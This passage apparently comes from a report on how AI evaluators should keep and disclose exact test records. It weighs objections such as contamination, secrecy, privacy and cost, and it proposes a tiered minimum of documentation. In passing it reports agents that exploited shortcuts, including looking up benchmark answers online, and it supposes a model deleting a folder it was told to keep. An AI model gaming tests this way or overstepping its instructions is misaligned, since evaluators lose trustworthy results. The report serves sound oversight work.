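Better benchmarks would not make exact records unnecessary. Kirgis and colleagues argue that no designer can foresee every shortcut an agent will find. Many input faults are easier to prevent than shortcuts, since a developer can check a template before the test, but even a perfect benchmark cannot stop a provider from changing its hidden prompt halfway through.

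Another objection is that models make mistakes when they read logs, so someone would have to check their findings, then check those checks, and so on. Kirgis and colleagues accept that the method is imperfect, but they think it is much easier for a model to look for one behaviour in a finished transcript than to act sensibly over thousands of steps. Much of the checking for input faults does not need a model. An ordinary program can search every prompt for the payroll rule and list the runs in which it is missing.

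### Objections to disclosure

Publishing test questions can spoil a test, because later models may learn the answers in training and agents may look them up. Kirgis and colleagues cite hacking agents that found answers in online blogs and web agents that navigated to a benchmark's data on Hugging Face. Published transcripts might also teach later models to recognise a particular test. These are good reasons to withhold the full logs of a test that people still use, but not to discard the logs or hide the settings. The evaluator can still publish a few questions that will not be used again.

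Logs may also contain dangerous material, such as a working attack on a computer system. Evaluators can replace each of these passages with a hash, so that a reviewer who has the original can confirm that nobody changed it. Most of the dangerous text is likely to be in the model's answers, while the settings, tool definitions and ordinary instructions are usually harmless. Some inputs are dangerous too, such as a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards, or an agent's own dangerous output when it becomes part of the next input. This risk justifies redacting some inputs but not withholding all of them.

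Companies may regard their system prompts as trade secrets. Companies that sign the Code, however, have already agreed to show the prompt to the AI Office and, where appropriate for the test, to outside evaluators they work with, who must agree to protect confidential information. Secrecy is therefore a reason not to publish the prompt, but a weak reason to withhold it from these evaluators. A company can also publish a cryptographic commitment to the prompt. If it uses the same random value throughout the test, readers can tell whether the prompt changed between runs.

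The Code does less for researchers who have no agreement with the company. Under it, some independent evaluators get free access to a model after its release, including its reasoning if available, but the Code doesn't mention the system prompt there. It doesn't entitle a university group that pays for the public API to see the prompt.

Evaluators also have material to keep secret, and protecting it can leave the developer without a record of the test. The Code forbids companies to store or analyse the inputs and outputs of outside evaluators' tests without their permission. In the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), one developer states that it neither logs nor retains this data, to protect the evaluators' material. This is a sensible way to protect secret test questions, but if something goes wrong in such a test, the developer cannot later show what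 the model received.

Splitting the record between the evaluator and the provider would solve most of this problem. The evaluator keeps every request, and the provider keeps a labelled copy of each version of its hidden prompt, chat template and settings. The provider returns the matching label with every response and stores none of the evaluator's text. After an incident, a reviewer both sides trust can combine the two parts to rebuild the input. If the service also edits the history or shrinks images, the provider has to report those changes to the evaluator at the time, because the reviewer could not otherwise be sure of them.

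Privacy matters much more when an agent reaches the open internet or real people take part than in tests with invented data, such as the file-server test. Dubois and colleagues recommend filtering out personal data before the analysis. An evaluator can publish the filtered log and keep the original under restricted access, but sometimes even keeping the original may not be allowed. The Code protects outside evaluators from retaliation when they come across confidential user data, but only if they collect no more of it than necessary and delete it as soon as legally feasible. After the deletion, the record is no longer exact, but the evaluator can still keep the rest of the input and note where the deleted passage was, how long it was and why it is missing.

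Cost is a serious objection for small organisations, more because of staff time than computing. In the earlier example of 200 calls, the agent's inputs came to about 10 million tokens. A grader that reads the finished conversation once processes 100,000 tokens, or 1 percent of that. Providers often charge less for repeated text, so the saving in money is smaller, but the figures support the claim by Kirgis and colleagues that reading logs is cheap compared with running more tests. Staff also have to redact logs, answer requests for access and check the grader's verdicts by hand. The network leaves open what evaluators with few resources should do first.

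Letting vetted reviewers read the logs addresses most of these objections, but how well this works depends on who vets them. A company that chooses who may read its logs can exclude its toughest critics, so a public body or the evaluator should have a say. Readers without access also have to trust the reviewers, which is harder to accept when the published claim is that a particular model knowingly broke a rule.

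### A tiered minimum

The minimum in the following table is a proposal and does not appear in any law, code or standard. It is based on the documents and arguments above and on faults researchers have found in real tests.

| Who | Minimum | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone who publishes a result | Model, provider, interface and dates of the test | A fine-tuned model wrote bad grammar in 10 or almost 90 percent of its answers, depending on the interface |
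| | System prompt in full, a redacted version with a hash, or "none sent" | Qwen2.5's template adds a prompt if the evaluator sends none |
| | Versions of the harness and scaffold, and the settings requested and applied | Gemini 3.1 Pro still reasons when an evaluator selects "none" in Inspect |
| | Rules for shortening the history, tool results and images | A model can lose a warning it read earlier |
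| | Layers of input saved, and number of runs checked and excluded | A fault in 10 percent of runs can more than triple a violation rate |
| Evaluators, in their own files | Every API request and response, before any filtering | By default, Inspect saves only the first five per model and those that end in an error |
| | Rendered prompts and token IDs, if the server can return them | Only the rendered prompt showed that Kimi K2's was missing a marker |
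| | The input and output of any model that grades | A grader can miss a rule too |
| Providers, for evaluators | The input token IDs, or the text of everything the service adds | GPT-5 mini noticed a date that was not in the evaluator's log |
| | A version label for the model, template and hidden prompt with each response | A provider can change any of them during a test |
| | The settings applied, and anything the service removed or shrank | OpenAI's service discarded o3's earlier reasoning |

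The items for publication would take up very little space. For the file-server test on a closed model, an invented example might read:

> The test consisted of 1,000 runs through the provider's Chat Completions API from 3 to 5 November 2026. The system prompt is in the appendix. The scaffold was Inspect's standard agent with its default prompt. Medium reasoning effort was requested, but the applied value is unknown. Tool results were cut at 16,384 bytes, and older results were cleared at 90 percent of the context window. It is unknown what text, if any, the provider added. All API requests were saved. A program searched every request for the payroll rule and found it missing from 12 runs, which the results exclude.

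This statement contains no test answers, dangerous material or personal data. Only the system prompt might need redaction. Readers can see from the two "unknown" entries what the evaluator could not check, and from the last sentence that somebody checked the rest.

A claim about a single run needs more documentation. If an evaluator reports that a model knowingly deleted a folder it had been told to keep, the publication should include the input to the call in which the model deleted it, with redactions if necessary. If the evaluator cannot publish that input, at least one independent reviewer should read it before publication. If nobody saved the input, the evaluator can report the deletion but should not claim that the model knew about the instruction.

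Evaluators with little money should start by saving every API request and response, which takes one option in Inspect and little storage. They can wait to read the logs until a result looks odd or somebody questions it, but they can't recover data they didn't save. For tests that support a model's release, the ten years in the EU Code is a reasonable time to keep the files.

The published items go only slightly beyond the network's guide, which already asks evaluators to document the provider and report the reasoning effort. The provider's items go much further than any current document. However, Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) notes that key AI companies have committed to giving outside evaluators access to their operations. Evaluators who negotiate such access could ask for version labels in the same agreement.
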